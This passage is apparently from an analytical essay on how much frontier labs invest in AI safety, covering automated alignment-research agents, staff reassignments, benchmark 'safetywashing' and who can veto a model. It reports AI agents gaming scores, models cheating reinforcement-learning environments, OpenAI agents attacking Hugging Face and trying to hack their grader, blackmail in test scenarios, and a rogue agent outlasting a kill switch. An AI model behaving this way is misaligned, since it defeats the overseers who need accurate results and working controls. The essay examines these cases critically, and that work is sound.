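Outside the labs, money can matter even more. A writer for ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, met many talented people in Beijing who would have liked to work on AI safety full-time. Independent safety organisations there have almost no money to employ them, whereas the writer estimates that Western philanthropists spend $250 million to $600 million a year on AI safety. More donations alone would not solve this, because Chinese law restricts foreign funding and steers local donors towards approved causes. Willing people can therefore outnumber paid positions, but a frontier lab with billions of dollars is in a very different situation.

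### AI agents as safety researchers

The argument about scarce researchers changes if AI agents can do the research, because a lab could then run more agents instead of hiring more people. Compute would buy research labour as well as experiments. The agents in Anthropic's first study cost about $22 an hour. At that price, $25 million would pay for about 1.1 million hours of work, equal to a year's work by about 570 people at 2,000 hours each. The value of those hours depends on how well the agents do research, which Anthropic has tested twice.

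#### The April 2026 experiment

In April, Wen and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, which is to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. People will face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. In the main test, the models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

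The agents tried to increase a score called the performance gap recovered:

(result of the method − result of the weak model) / (best possible result − result of the weak model)

The best possible result is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. If the weak model is right 60% of the time and that best result is 80%, a method that gets the strong model to 70% has recovered half the gap.

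Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. They recovered 97% of the gap within five days, working about 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000. In the example above, the two researchers would have raised the strong model's accuracy to about 65% and the agents to about 79%.

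If the two people worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours on the problem, about a seventh of the agents' total. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in its August study, their time would have cost $16,800, almost as much as the whole automated effort. So the agents achieved far more for similar money. The lab could also start another nine agents immediately, while finding two more researchers might take months.

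The 97% probably overstates how good the methods are, because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked and so adapt their methods to the test. When the researchers applied the best method to new kinds of task, it recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics but only 47% in programming. The second-best method made the programming results worse.

Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they applied the method too simply, but acknowledge that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with. Anthropic's summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), says the results do not make its models "general-purpose alignment scientists", since the company chose a problem with an unusually clear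 measure of success.

#### The August 2026 study

In August, Chen and colleagues tested how well AI agents could train a small open model out of ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, and each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one chip. A separate program scored the results on three to five public tests. It rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

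The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen, and to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for each of the seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours of searching to get ahead.

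Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The people could not see their results and try again, whereas the agents' best method came from about 150 scored attempts. Picking the highest score also favours methods that did well by luck. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at frontier labs might have done better, since they have stronger incentives and more time and resources.

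The results are also only weak evidence that agents can replace human ideas. The agents began with a survey of published research, and nearly all their methods for sycophancy built on one existing approach. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey, the agents closed about 21% of the gap to a perfect sycophancy score, compared with 29% with it, although this was a single trial. The agents seem to be very good at finding the best version of an idea people have already published.

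In a smaller test closer to a lab's own needs, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. That is more encouraging than April's failure to improve Claude Sonnet 4. But the audit covered only those ten failures, so the model could still have had many others.

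### Problems without a clear score

In both studies, people chose the problem and decided how to measure success. Many safety problems have no such measure. A lab may want to know whether a model would act against its users in a situation that no tester has thought of, or whether there is a mistake in a long argument that a system is safe. People have to judge the answers, and Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues (2026), who warn that people can miss an automated researcher's errors because human judgement is flawed.

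The agents found ways to cheat even with a clear score. In April, one found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it had the strong model pick that answer and ignored the weak model. Others changed one answer at a time and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answers. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks. In August, a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. Researchers could catch these tricks because they knew what a genuine solution had to do, which they might not know on a less defined problem.

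Anthropic suggests that a large number of ideas might make up for an agent's lack of "research taste", a sense of which ideas are promising. That works only if the lab can tell the good ideas from the bad ones. Suppose agents propose 1,000 methods, of which ten work, and a test passes nine of those ten. The table shows how much the result depends on how often the test also passes methods that don't work.

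| Failing methods that pass the test | Working methods that pass | Failing methods that pass (number) | Chance that a method that passed works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| 1% | 9 | 10 | 48% |
| 5% | 9 | 50 | 15% |

Running ten times as many agents would produce ten times as many working methods, but people would also have to weed out ten times as many false positives. Automation would then shift the shortage from people who propose ideas to people who can check them. Anthropic similarly says that evaluation could become the main bottleneck in alignment research.

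Anthropic ran into this problem while training its models in spring 2026. The models train on tasks that reward success, called reinforcement learning environments, and some of these let a model earn the reward by cheating. According to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to judge each one, and problems came in faster than people could deal with them. Some reviewers also dismissed real problems as false alarms. In April the company stopped all changes to these environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of those it was using.

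AI may get better at judgement too. For *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked its models what they would have done next. Its best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. This evidence is modest because another copy of Claude judged the results and Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the researcher could have done better.

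A lab can no longer easily blame a low safety share of compute on a shortage of researchers if the safety work has a clear score, because it could run more agents. The shortage is still a reasonable explanation for work that people must check. Agents also speed up capability work, which more often has clear scores, so safety work could fall behind even at a lab whose safety share stays the same.

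### Moving capability staff to safety work

A lab can also get more safety staff by reassigning people it already employs. In early April 2026, Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers moved from pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) or reinforcement learning to safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

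These moves began in April, as Fortune (2026) correctly reports, months before the summer's security incidents. They can look like a reaction to those incidents because Anthropic disclosed them only on 31 August, in a post about its response. The figure of 150 is the company's own, and no outside body appears to have checked it.

The number is large for Anthropic, which had roughly 2,300 employees at the end of 2025, according to Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic’s Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026). It equals about 6.5% of that total and exceeds the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai had counted there shortly before. Glass.ai included computer security in its count, so the same method might have found more than twice as many safety staff in May as in March, and far fewer again by August. A single headcount is therefore weak evidence of a lab's usual safety share of staff.

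A second round of moves was under way in November. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from its teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models). It was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Amodei announced this along with a delay to the company's next big training run.

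#### What the moves show about skill

The April moves show that Anthropic thought its product engineers could do useful security work within weeks. This isn't surprising, since tasks such as removing unnecessary access to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) take ordinary engineering skills. The moves don't show that the same engineers could design a new way to detect deception.

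The November moves are better evidence against the claim that only a few specialists can do safety work, because they include moves into alignment. Someone who has built reinforcement learning environments should be good at finding those where a model can cheat, and Anthropic believes that such flaws cause a disproportionate amount of misaligned behaviour. But the company hasn't published evidence of how much the transferred staff achieved. Newcomers also take up experienced researchers' time. If each of 100 newcomers needs four hours of help a week, the lab loses the equivalent of ten full-time experts until the newcomers can work alone.

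#### What the moves show about commitment

Transferring staff slows the work they leave, so it is a stronger sign of commitment than hiring extra people with spare cash. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), the user RogerDearnaley counts the November transfers among several sacrifices by Anthropic.

The April moves are the weaker evidence of commitment, because they were temporary and because even a company that cared only about profit would want to stop thieves from copying its most valuable models. The November moves include more work that mainly protects other people, but the company may have given up less than it seems, since its pretraining staff probably had less to do once it postponed its next large run.

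When a lab moves senior technical leaders to safety work, it gives up the work they could have done on its next model, and even a lab with plenty of cash can't quickly hire replacements. If skilled people are scarcer than money, then assigning the best of them to safety work for a long time is stronger evidence of a lab's commitment than a larger safety budget.

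## Does safety research depend on building frontier models?

A safety share treats safety work and capability work as rivals for the same chips and people. A lab can object that the two overlap, because safety researchers need capable models to study and capability work produces those models. The argument has three premises:

- Some hazards appear only in the most capable models.
- Researchers can study those hazards only with deep access to the models, which means being able to retrain them and examine their inner workings.
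- Only the companies that build the models have that access.

If all three are true, anyone who wants to study the most serious hazards has to build frontier models. Part of a lab's capability spending then supports its safety research, and a low safety share understates the lab's safety effort.

### Anthropic's version

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the need to do safety research on frontier models is a major reason the company exists. It gives four reasons. The most serious problems may arise only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers have to see how methods and hazards change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, proving it will probably require large models.

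Some of these reasons are stronger arguments for having large models than for having the largest. Debate, for instance, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that a person can judge the answer, requires models that can argue well. That level of skill is fixed, while the frontier keeps moving. Researchers can now download open models that are more capable than anything a lab had when Anthropic wrote the essay. Studying the effect of scale requires models of many sizes, including small ones. A better reason to work at the frontier is that new problems may arise as models approach human ability.

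Anthropic acknowledged that research motivated by safety could speed up the release of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers with systems far behind the frontier.

### Hazards that weak models don't have

In September 2026 Amodei argued that slowing AI down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying alignment on them, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

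The attack on Hugging Face supports his view that some hazards don't appear in weak models. OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that graded their performance. Researchers could not have found this problem in models too weak to carry out such an attack.

Some evidence also suggests that bad behaviour increases with capability. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, put models in scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information. Among 21 models from 2024 and 2025, those with more academic knowledge tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and good behaviour. That link is moderate, and the scenarios were fictional. Capability can also make a model less safe without making it deliberately behave worse. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives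 the example of GPT-5, which testers might judge less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-2 cannot produce a weapon design.

Researchers can deliberately create some hazards in weak models. *Core views* describes Anthropic's plan to train traits such as deception into small models too weak to be dangerous, and then study them. Anthropic did not plan to do this with models that could cause serious harm. Frontier models are therefore the wrong ones to use for experiments on some of the most worrying traits.

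The table shows what researchers needed for five findings from 2026.

| Finding | Models they studied | Access they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents attacked Hugging Face during a test | OpenAI's frontier models | OpenAI's internal records |
| Training reduced ten alignment failures | A small open model | Open to anyone |
| A promising method barely improved Claude Sonnet 4 | An older commercial model | Anthropic's training system |
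| Training improved an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 | An unreleased frontier model | Anthropic's training system |
| A model could score well on a safety test by always answering "unsafe" | 21 models from 2024 and 2025 | Ordinary customer access |

Two of the five examples required a frontier model, though five are too few to show what is typical. The second and third rows suggest that small models can be good enough for finding possible fixes, but that a lab may need its own commercial models to learn whether a fix still works in them, as it did in Claude Sonnet 4.

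Frontier models can also do safety research, as Claude Opus 4.8 did when it found the fixes for the small open model. This is a benefit of capability work, but researchers outside Anthropic can buy the same help once the company sells access to the model.

If today's models are an almost endless source of insight, as Amodei's comparison with bacteria suggests, safety researchers have plenty to study without a stronger one. Researchers' need for capable models may have been a good reason to build the current generation, but it is a weaker reason to hurry to the next. Amodei seems to agree, since he wants labs to slow down and use the extra time for alignment.

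### Access without building

Outsiders can test a frontier model without building one. The simplest way is through an API, a service that lets customers send text to a model and receive its answers. Wang and four co-authors, all independent researchers, used APIs to test models from nine organisations.

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) describes another test that requires only a model's answers. In each of 900 scenarios, a model decides whether to launch a system in a field such as healthcare or cybersecurity. The model can inspect evidence about the system's safety first or launch immediately. If it finds a problem, it can halt the launch, go ahead, or try to reduce the danger.

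A model's answers alone don't show why it behaves as it does. A footnote in *Core views* says that API access is not enough for interpretability, reinforcement learning or fine-tuning (training a finished model further on chosen examples). Anthropic concluded that it had to develop its own models. But this research requires access to a model's weights and training tools, which a developer can give to outside researchers.

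Amodei's 2026 plan to give embedded evaluators "employee-like" access accepts in principle that outsiders can study frontier models without building them. METR has already done so with unreleased Anthropic models. However, Mowshowitz thinks that labs have not fully delivered the access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect. Builders have better access than outsiders mostly because they decide who gets it. A lab that keeps outsiders away from its models therefore can't use their lack of access as proof that safety researchers must build models.

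Somebody has to build a model before anyone can study it. If only careless companies built them, safety researchers would need those companies' permission to study them. A safety-minded lab can guarantee access for its own staff. This is a good reason to want at least one such lab near the frontier, but the lab doesn't have to be ahead of everyone else to do that.

Published research tends to use outdated models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, education, coding and scientific reasoning. It measured the gap between the models in each paper and the best public model at the time, using Epoch AI's capability index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median gap was about 10 points, more than the 8 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about 4 points a year.

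These figures are only weak evidence that outsiders can't get access. Gringras and Salahshoor compared the tested models with public ones, which the researchers could presumably have used, and many papers tested a cheaper model when a better one from the same family was available. Among the 746 papers that gave the date of their tests and used a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.5 points. Gringras and Salahshoor did not test whether cost, access or slow publication caused the gap, and did not study safety research.

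### The Race to the Top

Another of Amodei's reasons for building frontier models is to influence other companies. He calls this strategy the "Race to the Top", and restated it in November 2026. Under it, a careful lab publishes safety methods others can copy, adopts responsible practices others must match to attract staff, and shares risk analyses that help the public oversee the industry. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

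He admits "a real tension" in the strategy. The leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In a footnote, he adds that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading.

Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks that even Anthropic's standards are far too low and that Anthropic could set the same example from second place.

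Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much good the example would have to do. If the field lost three of the 18 months in his main scenario because of Anthropic's lead, safety research would leave about 27% of the danger in place instead of about 21%. Better practices would then have to cut the remaining danger by almost a quarter to make up for the lost time. The model describes one lab, not an industry, and nobody knows how many months the field has lost because of Anthropic's lead. Still, the model shows that copying a few good practices might not be enough.

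### Can the argument excuse any amount of capability work?

Each new model may have hazards that weaker models lack, so a lab could use the argument that safety research needs frontier models to justify every training run. To prevent this, the lab would have to say in advance which experiments need the next model, why current models won't do, and what findings would make it stop. *Core views* partly does this. Anthropic planned to commit to developing models above certain capability levels only if it could meet safety standards, and said that strong evidence of an unsolvable problem should lead it to sound the alarm.

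Such plans depend on people who have reasons to continue. In public notes on *Core views*, Andy Matuschak objects that the essay never discusses incentives, although Anthropic's founders, funders and employees all have strong incentives to accelerate. He also objects that it doesn't explain why other labs would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. Amodei's account of recruitment partly answers the second objection but not the first. A company that earns billions from better models will tend to accept the safety argument for building them.

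Critics also point to the field's history, in which research with a safety motive helped start the race that now worries Amodei. Several future founders of Anthropic worked at OpenAI on scaling laws, which describe how models improve predictably with more compute and data. By Anthropic's own account, they then led the training of GPT-3, "arguably the first modern 'large' language model". Part of their motive was to create AI that could read and write, which would make experiments involving human values easier.

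Critics argue that other companies were unwilling to spend heavily on frontier models until OpenAI had shown that they worked, so the founders brought the race forward by years. Defenders reply that somebody else would soon have done the same. The critics are probably right that the founders sped things up, since rivals can learn from a public demonstration what is worth copying, but any estimate of how many years it saved them is a guess.

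*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early staff and investors the impression that the company would not push the frontier. Anthropic later released models, including Claude 3 Opus, that it described as advancing the frontier. The claim is harder to prove than it would be if there had been a written promise. But if it is accurate, Anthropic went from needing only to stay close to the frontier to leading it, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy.

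Safety work inside a lab can also raise its managers' confidence more than it raises safety. Suppose a lab would have released one model with a 2% chance of causing a disaster. Its safety team halves that risk, which reassures the managers enough to release three such models. The total chance of a disaster is now about 3%, even though each model is safer. Whether this happens depends on how managers respond to good news from the safety team, which a budget doesn't show.

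### Safety work that improves capability

According to the frontier argument, some capability work is really safety work. Work described as safety can also really be capability work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses its title to mean presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety. The paper examined whether common safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, measured anything other than capability.

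They combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks into a single capability score, using a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most across the models. This score captured about 71% of the variation in the original results. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means more capable models always score as safer, and −1 means they always score as less safe.

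| What the benchmark measures | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising moral considerations | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Treating groups fairly in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Not repeating a user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
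| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at about 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. A lab could improve its scores on these simply by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues criticised Google DeepMind for reporting results on part of a bias test as a safety measure, although that part correlated with capability at 0.77.

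This affects how much of a lab's reported safety work should count as safety. *Core views* defends training models on human preferences as safety research, partly because later safety methods built on it. But MT-Bench, which rewards answers people prefer, mostly tracks capability. A lab that classified all such training as safety work could report a high safety share while mainly improving its product.

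But the correlations don't show that the work was useless. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is safer in some ways, even if the improvement came from scale. Labs that build stronger models may also put more effort into training them to be safe, which would raise the correlation. Ren and colleagues conclude that researchers should concentrate on problems that scale alone won't solve. The negative correlations in the table are a good place to look for such problems.

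Their models are now more than two years old. The more recent study by Wang and colleagues covers only four benchmarks for AI agents, and suggests that the result can depend on how a test is scored. In one of the four, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and decides which were unsafe. The main score, F1, combines how many unsafe records the model catches with how often its warnings are correct. F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge, but for the proportion of safe records that a model recognised as safe, the correlation was only 0.16.

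F1 also has a flaw. If a fraction π of the records are unsafe, a model that answers "unsafe" every time scores:

2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so this score is 0.69. Five of the 21 models scored lower than that on the task of telling the records apart.

Wang and colleagues also show that a small sample can mislead. Across seven models, a correlation of −0.64 between two of the benchmarks suggested that models good at one tended to be bad at the other. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. Their study supports Ren and colleagues' advice to check each safety benchmark against capability, but it does not test whether the figure of about half still holds.

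### How much to add to the share

Suppose a lab has 100 units of research compute. It uses 6 for safety work, 30 to train its next frontier model and 64 for other capability work. Safety researchers account for 5% of the finished model's use. The table shows the lab's safety share of research compute under four ways of crediting capability work to safety.

| Capability work credited to safety | Units added | Safety share |
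|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6% |
| 5% of the training run | 1.5 | 7.5% |
| 5% of all capability work | 4.7 | 10.7% |
| The whole training run | 30 | 36% |

The 6% figure is usually the best evidence of commitment. If the lab would have trained the same model for its customers anyway, it gave up nothing extra by letting safety researchers use it. The middle rows better reflect the total effort behind the safety research, because the researchers could not have done the work without a model. Anthropic's 6% was closer to the first row because the company counted mixed work conservatively.

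Counting the whole training run towards safety makes sense only if the lab trained the model solely for safety research. The first version of Claude came closest. Anthropic trained it in spring 2022 and decided to prioritise using it for safety research over releasing it. Once a lab sells a model to millions of customers, safety research is a much smaller part of the model's use.

A lab that counts part of a new model's training as safety work should also count the danger the model adds. If the model in the example raised the required safety effort by 3 units, the lab would still be further behind than before, even after crediting 1.5 units of the training to safety.

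## Who inside a lab can stop a model on safety grounds?

When safety researchers find that a model is dangerous, the finding helps only if someone with decision authority acts on it. Decision authority is the recognised power to delay, restrict or stop a model's training, internal use or release. One objection to judging labs by their safety budgets is that this authority is better evidence of commitment, since one person with a veto may change more than a well-funded team that can only advise.

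The chance that a lab stops a dangerous model is the chance that its safety staff recognise the danger, multiplied by the chance that their warning stops the model. Suppose one lab's large safety team recognises 90% of dangerous models, but managers act on only a quarter of its warnings. That lab stops 22.5% of its dangerous models. If a second lab's small team recognises only half of them but can veto any model, that lab stops 50%.

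Giving someone a veto can also be evidence of a lab's commitment to safety. A lab indifferent to catastrophe might pay for advice it could ignore, but it would be reluctant to let anyone hold back a profitable product. But the evidence is weak until someone uses the veto, because an unused veto costs the lab nothing. OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute was weak evidence for the same reason until the compute was due.

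### Five tests of authority

Five questions help to separate real authority from an impressive title:

- **Who decides?** If a safety team recommends and the chief executive decides, the chief executive has the authority.
- **What can they stop?** OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a power to block public releases would not have prevented the attack.
- **Who can overrule them?** A veto that managers can reverse the same afternoon is only advice.
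- **Who can dismiss them?** People who can lose their jobs for using a power may never use it.
- **Do they see the evidence in time?** A board that learns about a danger after release can only limit the damage.

### Who decides, and what they can stop

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone he chooses makes the initial decision. Under the April 2025 version of the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can reject. The board can reverse the leaders' decision, and its Safety and Security Committee oversees the process.

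When OpenAI created that committee in 2024, Altman was a member and it could only make recommendations. That September, Altman left and the committee gained the power to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman*. The committee has four members and is chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

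The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?* describes the committee as able to halt releases, but Kolter described a milder power to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He may have meant a request that OpenAI has to obey, but he would not disclose whether the committee had ever held back a model. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, and Boston 25 News' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems explaining the decision. It is unclear from that explanation whether the committee played any part.

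Anthropic's rules are more explicit and cover more than releases. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make "the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They also decide on the development and deployment plans that depend on it. The RSO's duties include approving those decisions, which comes close to a veto on paper. But the policy has no procedure for resolving disagreements between the two, and an employee might find it hard to defy the chief executive.

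Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors, normally learn of these decisions afterwards. They must approve a risk report in advance only if a major reason for going ahead is marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose similar risks. This rule guards against an especially tempting excuse, but it doesn't apply if the chief executive and the RSO wrongly conclude that the model is safe in its own right.

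Google DeepMind relies on councils of insiders. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework gave bodies such as its AGI Safety Council the job of approving the company's response when a model approached a dangerous level of capability. Google DeepMind has no separate board or trust comparable to those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's executives could therefore overrule Google DeepMind, and Alphabet's directors, who answer to ordinary shareholders, could overrule those executives.

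Someone with the authority to stop a model also needs the technical means to do it. David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI and left in autumn 2026, cites an incident in which an AI "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. A veto would not have stopped the agent immediately after the switch failed.

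### Who can dismiss them

Kolter's position is fairly secure. He is a director of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware made his oversight a central part of the 2025 agreements that let the company restructure. The Independent reports that he can attend all meetings of the for-profit company's board and see the information it gets about safety decisions. OpenAI could not easily push him out without attracting the regulators' attention.

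Anthropic's RSO has no comparable protection in the scaling policy, so an RSO who blocked a model would depend largely on the board's support. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the Long-Term Benefit Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. The trust exercises its power through the directors it elects and removes. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, it is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company and expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security.

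The trust has less control over Anthropic's board than press reports often suggest when they say it controls a majority. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three of the seven directors by itself. Shareholders elect another three, and the founders hold a majority of those votes. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, is joining that committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

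The trust has three reliable votes and needs four for a majority. If it wanted to replace the chief executive and the founders objected, it would have to persuade the seventh director or one of the shareholders' three. It could not simply replace a seventh director who refused. The founders can't install a friendly majority alone either, so each side can block the other. That protects Anthropic against a sudden takeover, but the board may not decide quickly to stop a dangerous model.

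The people who supply the evidence need protection too. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. It accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation and, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, said they had mishandled sensitive information. The three had written to OpenAI's board and safety committees, urging the company to halt development of models that would be harder to monitor. Reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν για τους κινδύνους* reports that OpenAI denied dismissing them for raising concerns and said it agreed with the letter's central principle.

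The public evidence doesn't settle why OpenAI dismissed them. Even if the company was right about the confidential information, other employees may now hesitate to share a warning. Anthropic's policy is meant to reduce this problem. Staff can report breaches anonymously and send reports about the RSO to a board member. Anthropic also promises to protect staff from retaliation and not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

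### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

Formal power over a lab can fail when staff and investors oppose its use, as happened at OpenAI in November 2023. The board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent had full legal control of the company and owed its duty to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors. It dismissed Altman on 17 November. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many also had money at stake because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at roughly $86 billion. Within five days the board had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

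In *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, Nolan (2025) writes that Altman's dismissal was initially attributed to concerns about his leadership and his communication with the board, particularly about safety. She also cites reports that Murati, then the chief technology officer, and Sutskever both doubted that he should lead the company to AGI. Yet both signed the letter calling for his return, Sutskever after voting to dismiss him. Despite their doubts, they preferred his return to the collapse of the company.

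The OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman is weaker evidence about safety vetoes than it first appears. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the dismissal concluded in 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The directors had not identified a dangerous model, and they gave staff only a vague public explanation. Delaying one release and publishing the reasons would threaten employees' jobs and shares far less than removing a popular chief executive.

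The power to dismiss a chief executive can fail when staff are willing to follow the executive elsewhere. Anthropic's trust may face the same problem, because the company's employees also own shares and could work for rivals. A specific power to delay a model may therefore be more useful than a general power over the board, because its holders can use it without risking the whole company.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

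A lab can also limit its leaders' choices with a rule. Anthropic's first scaling policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause if its models were about to reach a new capability level before it had the safeguards for that level. It dropped this commitment in February 2026. It now has plans it intends to carry out whatever its rivals do, and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry that it doesn't promise to follow alone.

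Anthropic's main reason was that if it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Semafor reports that one executive told Time it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes a second reason. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

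The new policy still requires delay in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, which could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
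| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case | Delay until its own protections match theirs |

Neither rule applies when Anthropic is in a close race with a careless rival, which is when the race models predict that developers will take the fewest precautions. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but this does not commit it to pausing. The change leaves more to the judgement of the chief executive and the RSO.

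Williams and Freund worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A public promise meant that releasing such a model would do more damage to its reputation, and a real pause would have been a credible warning to the rest of the world. They also worry that companies that copied Anthropic's policy will weaken their own. Some people trusted Anthropic less after the change, because it had let them believe the pledge was firmer than it was.

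The old pledge had an escape clause. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second broadened this to cases where another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They warmed to the new policy because they prefer honesty to a promise the company won't keep. They also value the new risk reports, which explain why Anthropic decided to go ahead with its models.

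Their argument is a reasonable defence of candour, but an unreliable promise can still be useful if breaking it would be embarrassing. The new policy is also no harder to change. The chief executive and the RSO propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The people restrained by a future pledge could therefore propose removing it.

Amodei has since promised that Anthropic will stop if it can no longer build AI safely. Mowshowitz says Amodei doesn't explain why he expects to notice when that point comes, or to stop when it does. A promise like that depends heavily on the last of the five tests, because the company can keep it only if the evidence of danger reaches the right people.

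### Seeing the evidence in time

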